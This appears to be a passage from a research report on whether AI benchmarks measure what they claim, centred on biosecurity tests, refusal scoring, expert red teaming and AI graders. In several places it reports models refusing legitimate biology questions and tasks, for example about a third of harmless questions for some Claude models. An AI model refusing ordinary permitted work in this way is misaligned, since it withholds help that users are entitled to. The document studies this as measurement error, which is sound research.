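Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other capabilities, two benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more strongly on average than two with different labels (the difference was 0.00). For example, a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

Safety benchmarks with the same label correlated with each other 0.29 less, on average, than capability benchmarks with the same label did. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative, so two bias tests may rank models in unrelated orders. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate.

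Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without drawing on the same ability, so the researchers also looked at individual questions. They used the simplest form of item response theory, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly depends only on its ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. One unit more ability raises this to 73%.

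For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, first giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each benchmark. Both fits used 80% of the answers and were tested on the remaining 20%. The researchers measured prediction by the AUC, which is the chance that a fit gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If separate abilities barely improve the AUC, one ability is enough to describe both benchmarks.

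| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

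Modeling separate abilities helps even less for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, which supports the result from the rankings. The paper's confidence intervals for these gains are very narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for knowledge with reasoning), but they come from resampling questions, not models, so they don't show how much the gains would change with a different set of 53 models.

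The largest gain, for refusal with over-refusal, is harder to interpret. Scores on the two correlate at −0.42, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The single-ability fit assumes that more ability raises both scores, so it can't describe scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behavior scores for this reason but don't mention doing so for over-refusal. The gain of 0.062 could therefore come from a single trait, general reluctance to answer, that moves the two scores in opposite directions.

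The two analyses occasionally disagree. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates fairly well (0.57) with a reasoning benchmark about matching database records, but modeling separate abilities for the two benchmarks improves the AUC by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, but probably for different reasons.

### When format matters more than subject

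Part of the data nearly forms a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Several bias benchmarks score gender bias and racial bias separately, so the two kinds of bias can serve as traits and the benchmarks as methods. If the scores reflected the kind of bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark.

The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. This severely violates Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, which requires the opposite. The gap is hard to explain by models biased about gender usually being biased about race too, because the different benchmarks should then also have agreed with one another.

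The researchers next looked at how benchmarks are scored, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They ran a regression across pairs of benchmarks to see whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how strongly the pair correlated. They obtained p-values by shuffling, using a partial Mantel test.

| How the researchers divided formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
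|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, or free answers judged by an AI model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judged by an AI model, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, the coefficients for concept and format are both statistically significant, and the format coefficient is about twice as large. With two formats, the effect of concept disappears, and the gap between the coefficients is larger for models released from October 2024 onward (0.84) than for earlier ones (0.43).

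The two-format result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's lists, an AI judge scores nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so being scored by an AI judge is almost equivalent to being about refusal. Of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 benchmarks, just 35 share only a format or only a concept. Nineteen of those 35 involve the same multiple-choice refusal test. The other 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and general capability would make those agree regardless of format.

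The three-format comparison is fairer because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and short-answer tests. The multiple-choice refusal test is also informative, though it is a single case. It covers the same subject as the other refusal benchmarks, but its ranking of models resembles those of other multiple-choice tests, such as a set of law-school admission questions, with which it correlates at 0.50. Even here, the question-level analysis favored separate abilities, with a gain of 0.030, so format doesn't explain everything.

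Researchers could test the effect of format in biology more cleanly by asking about the same skill in several formats. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, already uses both multiple-response questions and open questions graded with a rubric. Most developers rely heavily on one kind of scoring. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching alone, while 17.1% used an AI judge for at least some answers and 13.0% used human ratings. Scores on benchmarks that all use exact matching could correlate partly because the scoring method is the same, and the correlations alone would not reveal this.

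### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Desai and colleagues also devised a test for benchmarks that seem to measure something other than their stated subject. They take a benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks for the suspected concept, ignoring sign, and subtract its average correlation with the other benchmarks under its current label. A positive result favors the suspected concept.

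BBQ measures social bias with short questions. In a typical question, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly about missing information, and its accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company could improve its reported bias result by making its model better at reasoning without making it any less biased.

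The test doesn't show that BBQ measures reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are nearly interchangeable in this data, so BBQ may just track general capability. The bias benchmarks also agree so poorly with each other that almost any benchmark that depends on general capability would appear not to belong with them. The test can still support a benchmark's existing label, as it did for OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark whose correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlations with three capability concepts.

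A biosecurity evaluator could apply the same calculation to a cell-culture test by comparing how strongly it correlates with other cell-culture tests and with physics or programming tests. The evaluator would first need several cell-culture tests, since a single comparison test might be faulty.

### A weapons benchmark in the sample

The benchmarks listed in the paper's appendix include one on weapons knowledge, the full WMDP, whose biology section is the WMDP-Bio test that many developers use. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The researchers drew 1,000 of them and computed one score, so the paper has no separate result for biology. The closest benchmark to another biology test is MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, which the researchers labeled as knowledge.

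WMDP shares the label "unsafe behavior" with a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. Knowing about dangerous pathogens has little to do with flattering users, so there was little reason to expect scores on the three benchmarks to correlate.

As a group, these three benchmarks behave much like capability tests. The researchers reversed the scores so that more hazardous knowledge counted as a higher score, then paired the benchmarks with capability benchmarks. Treating the abilities as separate improved predictions by only 0.016 for these pairs, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label. This is what one would expect if tests of hazardous knowledge work like other knowledge tests. But the 0.016 is an average over three very different benchmarks, so it is only weak evidence about WMDP.

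Refusals are another problem for WMDP scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong answer. It could therefore have scored at most 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the score is a very poor measure of what the model knows. A weaker model that answered everything could easily have scored higher, which would lower the correlation between WMDP and any test that doesn't provoke refusals. Dropping the refused questions would help, but those may be the most hazardous ones. Testing a version of the model without safeguards would be better.

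The study includes only one weapons benchmark, in one format, so it can't show whether biorisk tests agree. The researchers also left out any benchmark that needed human scoring or more than one exchange with the model. That rules out expert grading of protocols, expert red teaming and uplift trials, so the study doesn't cover most of the disagreements that matter for biosecurity.

### How much is general capability

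Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general capability from their correlations. This omission limits their most striking result. If one dimension dominates every capability benchmark, reasoning and knowledge tests will look alike in the raw scores even if each also measures something distinct. Partial correlations, as in the previous section, could reveal those differences. Steady progress is unlikely to explain the findings, because eight of the nine main results held in both halves when the models were split by release date. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer significant.

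Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, separated general from specific ability using more than 4,000 AI models' answers to six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models. They compared several explanations of the answers and preferred a bifactor model, which gives each AI model a general ability that affects every question and a separate ability for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for general ability alone. The benchmarks therefore measure much of the same ability, but each also measures something the others don't.

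What a benchmark measures beyond general ability need not be the skill in its name. As a check, the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the statistical models, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. They concluded that benchmark labels only partly explain what remains after accounting for general ability. A "biology factor" that fits well would need the same check before anyone took it as evidence of biological skill.

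General ability rose by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The ability specific to GPQA, the graduate science test, rose by only 0.07, so larger models did better on GPQA almost entirely because they were better in general. MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, was an exception because the ability specific to it rose by 0.52.

The study also gives a reason for caution about adjusting for general capability in the strongest models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% (about 40 models) was still in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Two reasonable measures of general capability can rank models similarly overall but differ on which are best, and the best models are the ones biosecurity evaluators care most about.

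Safety benchmarks give less uniform results. In 2024, *Safetywashing* reported that many of them closely track general capability. Desai and colleagues see their results on bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior as support for this, but the effect is small. Benchmarks of these four concepts had absolute correlations only 0.04 higher with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts.

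*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dimension explained only 47% of the variance among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, while three dimensions explained 77%. The paper calls these three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Tests of refusing harmful requests fell at one end of the refusal strictness dimension and an over-refusal test fell at the other, which supports treating refusal and over-refusal as opposite ends of one trait.

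But the three dimensions also match how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as judge. Both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group search the answer for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scoring model, though one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is meant to test refusal of harmful requests. With eight benchmarks, this could be a coincidence, or the scoring method could have created some of the apparent structure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the dimensions are summaries, not necessarily validated constructs.

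### Saturation in biology benchmarks

Another problem with biology benchmarks is that models now get nearly everything right on many of them. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reported that the publicly described biorisk benchmarks had all saturated quickly, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

Saturation can hide agreement between tests. Suppose two benchmarks, each with 200 questions, measure the same ability. In an early generation of models, the average score is 55% and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The random choice of questions adds an error of about 3.5 points to each score. Each benchmark therefore has a reliability of about 0.95, and the two should correlate at about 0.95.

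In a later generation of models, the average score is 97% and true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The chance error has also shrunk, to about 1.2 points, but it is now larger than the real differences between models. Reliability and the expected correlation both fall to about 0.41. An evaluator who looked only at the newer models might conclude that the benchmarks measure different things, although the benchmarks have not changed.

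Pooling the two generations doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of old and new models, the gap between 55% and 97% is enough to make two benchmarks correlate at about 0.79, even if their rankings within each generation are unrelated. That correlation would show only that both benchmarks separate old models from new ones.

Questions that still separate current models are better. In the version of item response theory that researchers often use for this, a question's usefulness at a given ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer and *a* is how sharply the question separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. For a given *a*, a question is most useful when models have a 50% chance of getting it right. At 97% it is about a ninth as useful, so a benchmark with hundreds of easy questions may separate models no better than one with very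 few questions of the right difficulty.

Ellison and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, took this approach to dual-use biology benchmarks in August 2026. They found many uninformative tasks, but also a "discriminating frontier" of tasks that still separate models. The difficult tasks on which models have recently improved are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk. That theoretical link matters because item response theory can show that a task separates models, but not that it predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

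RAND's summary of the study doesn't report correlations between benchmarks, and statistics about individual tasks can't replace them. A task can separate models very well for reasons unrelated to biological skill, such as some models refusing it. To find out whether the difficult tasks measure biological skill, researchers would have to check whether models that pass them in one benchmark also pass difficult tasks on the same skill in another, preferably one with a different format. Justen's eight biology benchmarks would provide 28 pairwise correlations for a first attempt, though researchers would have to adjust them for release date.

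## SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5: knowledge tests, computer tasks and expert conversations

SecureBio had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It gave the model knowledge tests and tasks to carry out on a computer, and had biologists hold long conversations with it. The results provide little basis for a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because hardly any subject has a score from more than one method.

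### Four knowledge tests

| Test | Subject | Format | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory work with viruses | Multiple-response, some questions with images | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | Modelled on the virology test, text only | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with selected human pathogens | Modelled on the virology test, text only | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
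| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | Free answers marked with a rubric | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5's virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded for any model. On World Class Biology, three older OpenAI models did better on the questions they answered.

The margins of error are small, apparently because they reflect only how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. A different set of questions could change the scores much more. The standard error from the choice of questions could be up to 2.8 points for the 322 virology questions and 5.1 points for the 96 World Class Biology questions.

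Multiple-response scoring is harsh. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that each virology question has four to ten statements, and that a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of full credit on a seven-statement question is 0.9⁷, or 48%. At 95% accuracy per statement, the chance is 70%. A slight tendency to select too many statements could therefore lower a model's score a lot on every test with this format.

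The scores also can't show which subject GPT-5.5 is best at. It scored 12.7 points higher on human pathogens than on virology, but the pathogen questions may just be easier. Comparing the model with human specialists would normally help, because specialists find easy questions easier too. But GPT-5.5 ranked above all the specialists on all four tests, so the comparison gives the same result four times. (One specialist was an exception on World Class Biology, after answering only two questions.)

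### Three subjects in one format

SecureBio wants its tests to measure different things. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, says each test should measure one specific capability, so that evaluators can combine tests to cover a particular route to an attack. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe the molecular biology, pathogen and World Class Biology tests as covering distinct areas of capability. Calling these areas distinct is a claim of discriminant validity, and testing it requires scores from many models.

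The virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests share a design, so if models ranked differently on them, the format would be very unlikely to be the reason. The virology test includes images, but SecureBio also reports scores on a text-only subset, which removes that difference.

If the three tests ranked models in the same order, that could be because they all measure laboratory knowledge, skill at answering multiple-response questions or general capability. Cai notes that scores were rising on every biology test his team tracked, and that trends in biology resemble those in other fields.

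Another reason the virology and pathogen tests would probably agree is that their content overlaps. Both cover isolating viruses, genetically modifying them, growing tissue and troubleshooting experiments. The pathogen test applies these skills to viruses that a panel of experts considered especially concerning. The virology and molecular biology tests are a better pair for testing discriminant validity, because the virology test deliberately leaves out general molecular biology.

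World Class Biology differs from the other three tests in both subject and format. GPT-5.5 set a record on virology but trailed older models on World Class Biology, and either difference could explain this. Of the six correlations among the four tests, three are between different subjects in the same format, and three are between tests that share neither. None is a validity value, which is a correlation between tests of the same subject in different formats, so these tests couldn't show convergence even with results from hundreds of models.

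### Tasks on a computer

SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 two sets of tasks with access to software tools. On ABC-Bench, which covers DNA design and laboratory automation, GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but was not the best model on any of them. ABLE has nine tasks from a protein-design project, from planning the work to choosing the most promising designs. GPT-5.5 was about level with other leading models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but on most of the tasks it refused so often that few attempts were left to compare.

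The knowledge tests and the computer tasks differ in subject as well as method, so these results don't establish that GPT-5.5 knows more biology than other models but is no better at using it, though that is possible. The knowledge tests have no section on protein design, and the computer tasks have none on troubleshooting a virus culture. The model also lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with biology. For example, it sometimes submitted Python code with the wrong indentation, which a biologist would consider trivial but which may earn no credit on a test that runs the code.

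ABLE also mixes methods across its tasks. Another AI model grades the plan against a rubric, while most of the other tasks have reference answers or a list of acceptable ones. Averaging all nine scores would combine graded protocols with tasks much closer to a knowledge test.

### Refusals as method variance

Whether a model answers a question depends on its knowledge, its safety training and any filters around it. A test that scores refusals as zero therefore combines the model's ability and its tendency to refuse in one score.

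Suppose a test has 50 routine questions, of which a model could answer 70%, and 50 hazardous ones, of which it could answer 40%. Its true score is 55%. If it refuses all the hazardous questions, none of three scoring methods gives that result: counting refusals as zero gives 35%, excluding them gives 70%, and counting them as correct, as OpenAI does to get an upper limit, gives 85%.

The choice of scoring also changes how models rank. These are the results for World Class Biology, where SecureBio reports that each of the three older models refused about 16% of the questions:

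| Model | Refusals excluded | Refusals as zero | Possible score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | 53.1% | 53.1% to 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | 48.0% | 48.0% to 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% to 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 53.2% | 50.6% | 50.6% to 55.5% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last when refusals are excluded and second when they are scored as zero. This treats its 53.2% as a score that excludes refusals. If that score already counts them as zero, excluding them raises it to 55.9%. GPT-5.5 would then still rank last with refusals excluded, but would roughly tie for first with refusals scored as zero. The last column gives the range of scores each model could have got, from answering every refused question wrong to answering them all right. The four ranges overlap, so these scores can't establish which model knows most.

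Excluding refused questions from the score works worst when a model refuses a lot. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it answered fewer than 10% of the questions. It also outscored GPT-5.5 on molecular biology, where it refused more than half the questions. The questions it answered may be easier or harder than the rest, so it would be fairer to score GPT-5.5 on only those questions.

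Counting refusals as correct, by contrast, makes a more cautious model look more capable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory know-how, and an adjusted 90.0% with refusals counted as correct. It therefore passes the 80% expert threshold only on the adjusted score. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

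All three rules also assume that a refusal contains no answer. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 often said that it couldn't help and then offered a supposedly safer alternative that met some of the original task's criteria. Every attempt at ABLE's planning task included a refusal, but some still earned marks. The refusal-corrected score excludes all of these attempts, so planning has no refusal-corrected score.

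In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) separated refusals by the AI provider from those added by a second safety system that checks the draft answer. On legitimate biology questions, the provider's refusals alone were 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. If refusals are scored as zero, a Claude model could lose about a third of the available points on harmless questions for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

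For the GPT-5.5 assessment, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests, so the refusals came from the model itself. The filters were on when SecureBio tested GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because the test conditions were different.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' refusal scores change from day to day, which suggests that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. If evaluators gave two tests on different days, a change in the safeguards could lower the correlation between their scores.

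More worryingly, refusals can look like evidence of a biology trait. A cautious model refuses hazardous biology questions in a knowledge test, a planning task and a conversation, but answers questions about repairing an amplifier. If refusals count as zero, the biology scores agree with one another across methods and disagree with the electronics scores. That pattern counts as evidence of a trait under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but here it would reflect caution. Evaluators should include refusals if they want to know what help the public can get from a released model, but not if they want to know what the model can do.

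To avoid these problems, SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models that have not learned to refuse. It received one for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused a task about DNA-synthesis screening outright, while the version without learned refusals set a new record on it.

Removing the refusals may change a model's performance in other ways, though the differences OpenAI reports are small. On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a protein, the normal version of Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35. On a task about how viruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45.

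### Expert red teaming as a measurement

Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They wanted to assess which questions the model would answer and the extent of its knowledge.

The experts were impressed by GPT-5.5's reasoning. In one conversation, an expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study. It also correctly interpreted two of that study's figures. In another conversation, it misread a published paper and repeated the mistake until someone pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution about practical details probably limits how much it helps novices, but that the model might help experienced people plan sophisticated work.

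This judgement about which kinds of user a model would help adds information that no knowledge test can provide directly. But it can't be used in a correlation, which needs a score or at least a rank for several models. "Impressively nuanced" doesn't show how far GPT-5.5 is ahead of GPT-5.4, or whether it is ahead of a model these experts never questioned. The experts did compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, but found this difficult because the two models had different safeguards.

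Asking each expert for a mark out of ten would not be enough. If one virologist rates a model 8 and one microbiologist rates it 5, the model may be better at virology, or the virologist may be more generous. To separate these explanations, several experts have to rate the same models on the same skill, without discussing them first. Evaluators can then estimate how reliable one expert's ratings are from how strongly the experts' ratings correlate. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

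reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.56. This raises the highest expected correlation with a knowledge test of reliability 0.95 from 0.53 to 0.73. This calculation assumes that the experts make independent errors. If they talk before rating, they may share a mistaken impression, and their agreement will make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

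Simple percentages of agreement can mislead too. Two experts who each call 90% of models "dangerous" at random will agree 82% of the time. This is likely to matter with leading models, since most of them now impress specialists.

Such a study would not take very much expert time. At 22 hours per model, questioning eight models on one skill would take 176 hours, though the experts would have to divide their time differently so that each rated every model. Evaluators would also need to hide the models' names and knowledge-test scores from the experts. Epoch AI considers benchmarks the only type of biorisk evaluation that is easy to compare numerically, because developers usually publish too little about the other types for outsiders to interpret them.

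SecureBio's expert conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol again produced a written verdict. The experts found that the model gave specialists meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was poor. This time SecureBio used the version without learned refusals, so even an informal comparison with the verdict on GPT-5.5 could not separate differences in ability from differences in refusals.

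### Later models on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for Astra report SecureBio's results for two later models. With GPT-5.5, that makes three models with scores on three of the tests:

| Model | Virology | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | World Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5% | 60.0% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
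| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | – | 65.9% | 61.6% |

Astra is first on virology, while Sol is first on the other two tests that all three models took. The rank correlations are:

| Pair of tests | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Virology with human pathogens (same format) | 0.5 |
| Virology with World Class Biology (different format) | 0.5 |
| Human pathogens with World Class Biology (different format) | 1.0 |

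Three models are too few to establish whether sharing a format matters, although these figures suggest it doesn't. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly one time in six and correlate at 0.5 or higher half the time. The usual confidence interval can't be calculated for fewer than four models. The result also depends on a gap of 0.6 points between Sol and Astra on the pathogen test. If Astra had scored just above Sol, the first correlation would be 1.0 and the third would be 0.5. All three models are also successive releases from one company, so a high correlation could just reflect progress over time.

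Scores for a single model also vary between reports. In April, SecureBio gave pre-release GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% on World Class Biology, but the GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7%. The 6.5-point gap is more than ten times the stated margin of error, and differences in how refusals were treated can explain less than half of it. The April version was not final, so the model may have changed. A score of 59.7% would have put GPT-5.5 ahead of two of the three older models that outscored it.

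The virology test has similar problems. Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Sol in SecureBio's tests but only 0.3 points higher in OpenAI's own (55.8% against 55.5%). OpenAI used 350 questions for Sol and 322 for Astra. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that earlier reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had also used a slightly different set of questions from the final version. A matrix built from company reports would have method variance of this kind in every cell.

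SecureBio's public dashboard is a better source. SecureBio says it covers models from nine companies on over a dozen measures, with the same settings for every model. That may be enough to test whether virology and molecular biology are distinct, as long as researchers also have each model's refusal rate and adjust for general capability. The dashboard also combines the results into a single Bio Capabilities Index, which summarizes the tests well if they mostly rank models in the same order. In that case, however, the tests are less distinct than SecureBio intends.

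### Two skills in two formats

OpenAI's own tests are closer to the layout that Campbell and Fiske recommended. Four of them cover two capabilities, each in a format with set options and an open-ended one. These are Astra's scores, followed by the scores with refusals counted as correct:

| Capability | Set options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | SecureBio's virology test: 55.8%, 63.1% (expert threshold 31%) | ProtocolQA: 41.4%, 45.4% (threshold 54%) |
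| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | Test written with Gryphon Scientific: 63.3%, 90.0% (threshold 80%) | TroubleshootingBench: 48.4%, 63.5% (threshold 36.4%) |

Astra is far above the expert threshold on one test of laboratory work and below it on the other, regardless of how refusals are counted. The tests may still converge, because their thresholds come from different people answering questions of different difficulty. The virology test's threshold comes from 36 virologists, and ProtocolQA's comes from 19 scientists with varied laboratory experience.

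Convergence depends on whether the tests rank models in the same order, which is still unclear from the results for Sol and Astra. Between the two models, the virology and TroubleshootingBench scores rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points, while the ProtocolQA score fell by 2.1 points, only about two of its 108 questions.

Researchers could test the effect of format better by giving the same models both versions of ProtocolQA. Its questions involve correcting an error in a published laboratory procedure, and OpenAI made the open-ended version by rewriting multiple-choice questions. Since the content is nearly identical, the two sets of scores should correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow, and any shortfall would directly estimate the effect of format.

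## Graded protocols checked against the laboratory

A mark for a written protocol is useful to a biosecurity evaluator only if protocols with high marks work more often than protocols with low ones. Testing this requires a laboratory, so researchers usually check instead whether different graders give the same protocol the same mark.

### How a plan becomes a score

Graders normally work from a rubric, a list of things that earn or lose points. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a paper on a robotic system that plans and adapts biology experiments, uses a rubric worth 100 points. A protocol can earn up to 30 points for covering the functions on a checklist. Two other parts start at 30 and 20 points and lose points for each defect. Document structure and keeping the required parameters are worth 10 points each.

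The largest deduction for a single defect is 4 points, so a protocol with one mistake that ruins the whole experiment could still score 96.

Adding up points is a poor way to score a protocol in which every step has to work, because it can rank two models correctly and still badly understate the difference between them. Suppose such a protocol has 14 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has an average mark of 95%, but only 49% of its protocols work. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time has an average mark just 10 points lower, but only 10% of its protocols work.

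### Agreement between graders

RAND tested whether an AI model could do the grading. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had 11 language models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques, which an automated grader marked against rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest. Preliminary checks suggested that the automated grader was as good as human experts, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also reported difficulties in designing the rubrics, such as deciding how to handle the order of steps. Scores correlated with general reasoning ability, so high marks may not reflect a separate skill at writing protocols.

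A follow-up gives figures for accuracy. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used 48 questions from the earlier project, each with a list of 1 to 22 criteria. Three biologists with doctorates had marked one model's answers, and the researchers treated the average of their marks as the truth. The table shows how far other graders were from that average, on a scale where 0.10 is a tenth of the available marks:

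| Grader | All criteria at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| People without biology training beyond an introductory course | 0.187 | – |

GPT-4.1, the best automated grader, seems to have done about as well as the non-experts, three research assistants with little background in biology. Its lead looks clear here, but the report's regression puts it at only 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

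An average error of 0.12 also doesn't establish that the grader ranks answers correctly. If the experts' marks were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a grader that gave every answer 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.10 without distinguishing good answers from bad. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model. A much stronger model's answers may be harder to grade because its mistakes are likely to be subtler.

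Other studies report closer agreement, but on easier questions. For *LabCompiler* (2026), two blinded experts independently marked a sample of answers using the same rubrics as an AI judge. The experts' overall scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the judge's on every task. Overall scores can match even when individual scores differ. For example, if the judge gives two protocols 80 and 40 and the experts give them 40 and 80, both average 60.

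In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts checked an AI judge's evaluations of 18 protocols. They agreed well about whether the judge was right, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.66 to 0.95. But they read the judge's reasoning before deciding, which could have pushed them all towards the same answer. It would have been a harder test if the experts had marked the protocols without seeing the judge's reasoning.

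A rubric's scoring scale also affects agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers general research reports rather than biology, found that replacing three levels of credit with a yes or no raised agreement between human and AI graders by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because graders who mark at random agree more often with two options than with three.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has an AI grader consider each criterion separately for 149 tasks based on published protocols. Two grader models gave similar scores, which is good evidence that the choice between them matters little, but AI graders can share biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Human experts who use an AI grader's rubric will also share any mistakes in it. If the rubric leaves out a step that the experiment needs, the experts and the AI can agree perfectly on a high mark for a protocol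 that fails.

### Fifteen experts and 942 answers

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts. Fifteen specialists in biology, biosecurity and covert operations marked 942 answers from one unnamed open model. Each marked roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out at three to six specialists per answer.

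They rated accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how hazardous publishing it would be. On scales from 0 to 10, the averages were 7.32 for accuracy, 4.75 for completeness and 3.43 for hazard. The model's answers were usually right but often too incomplete to act on.

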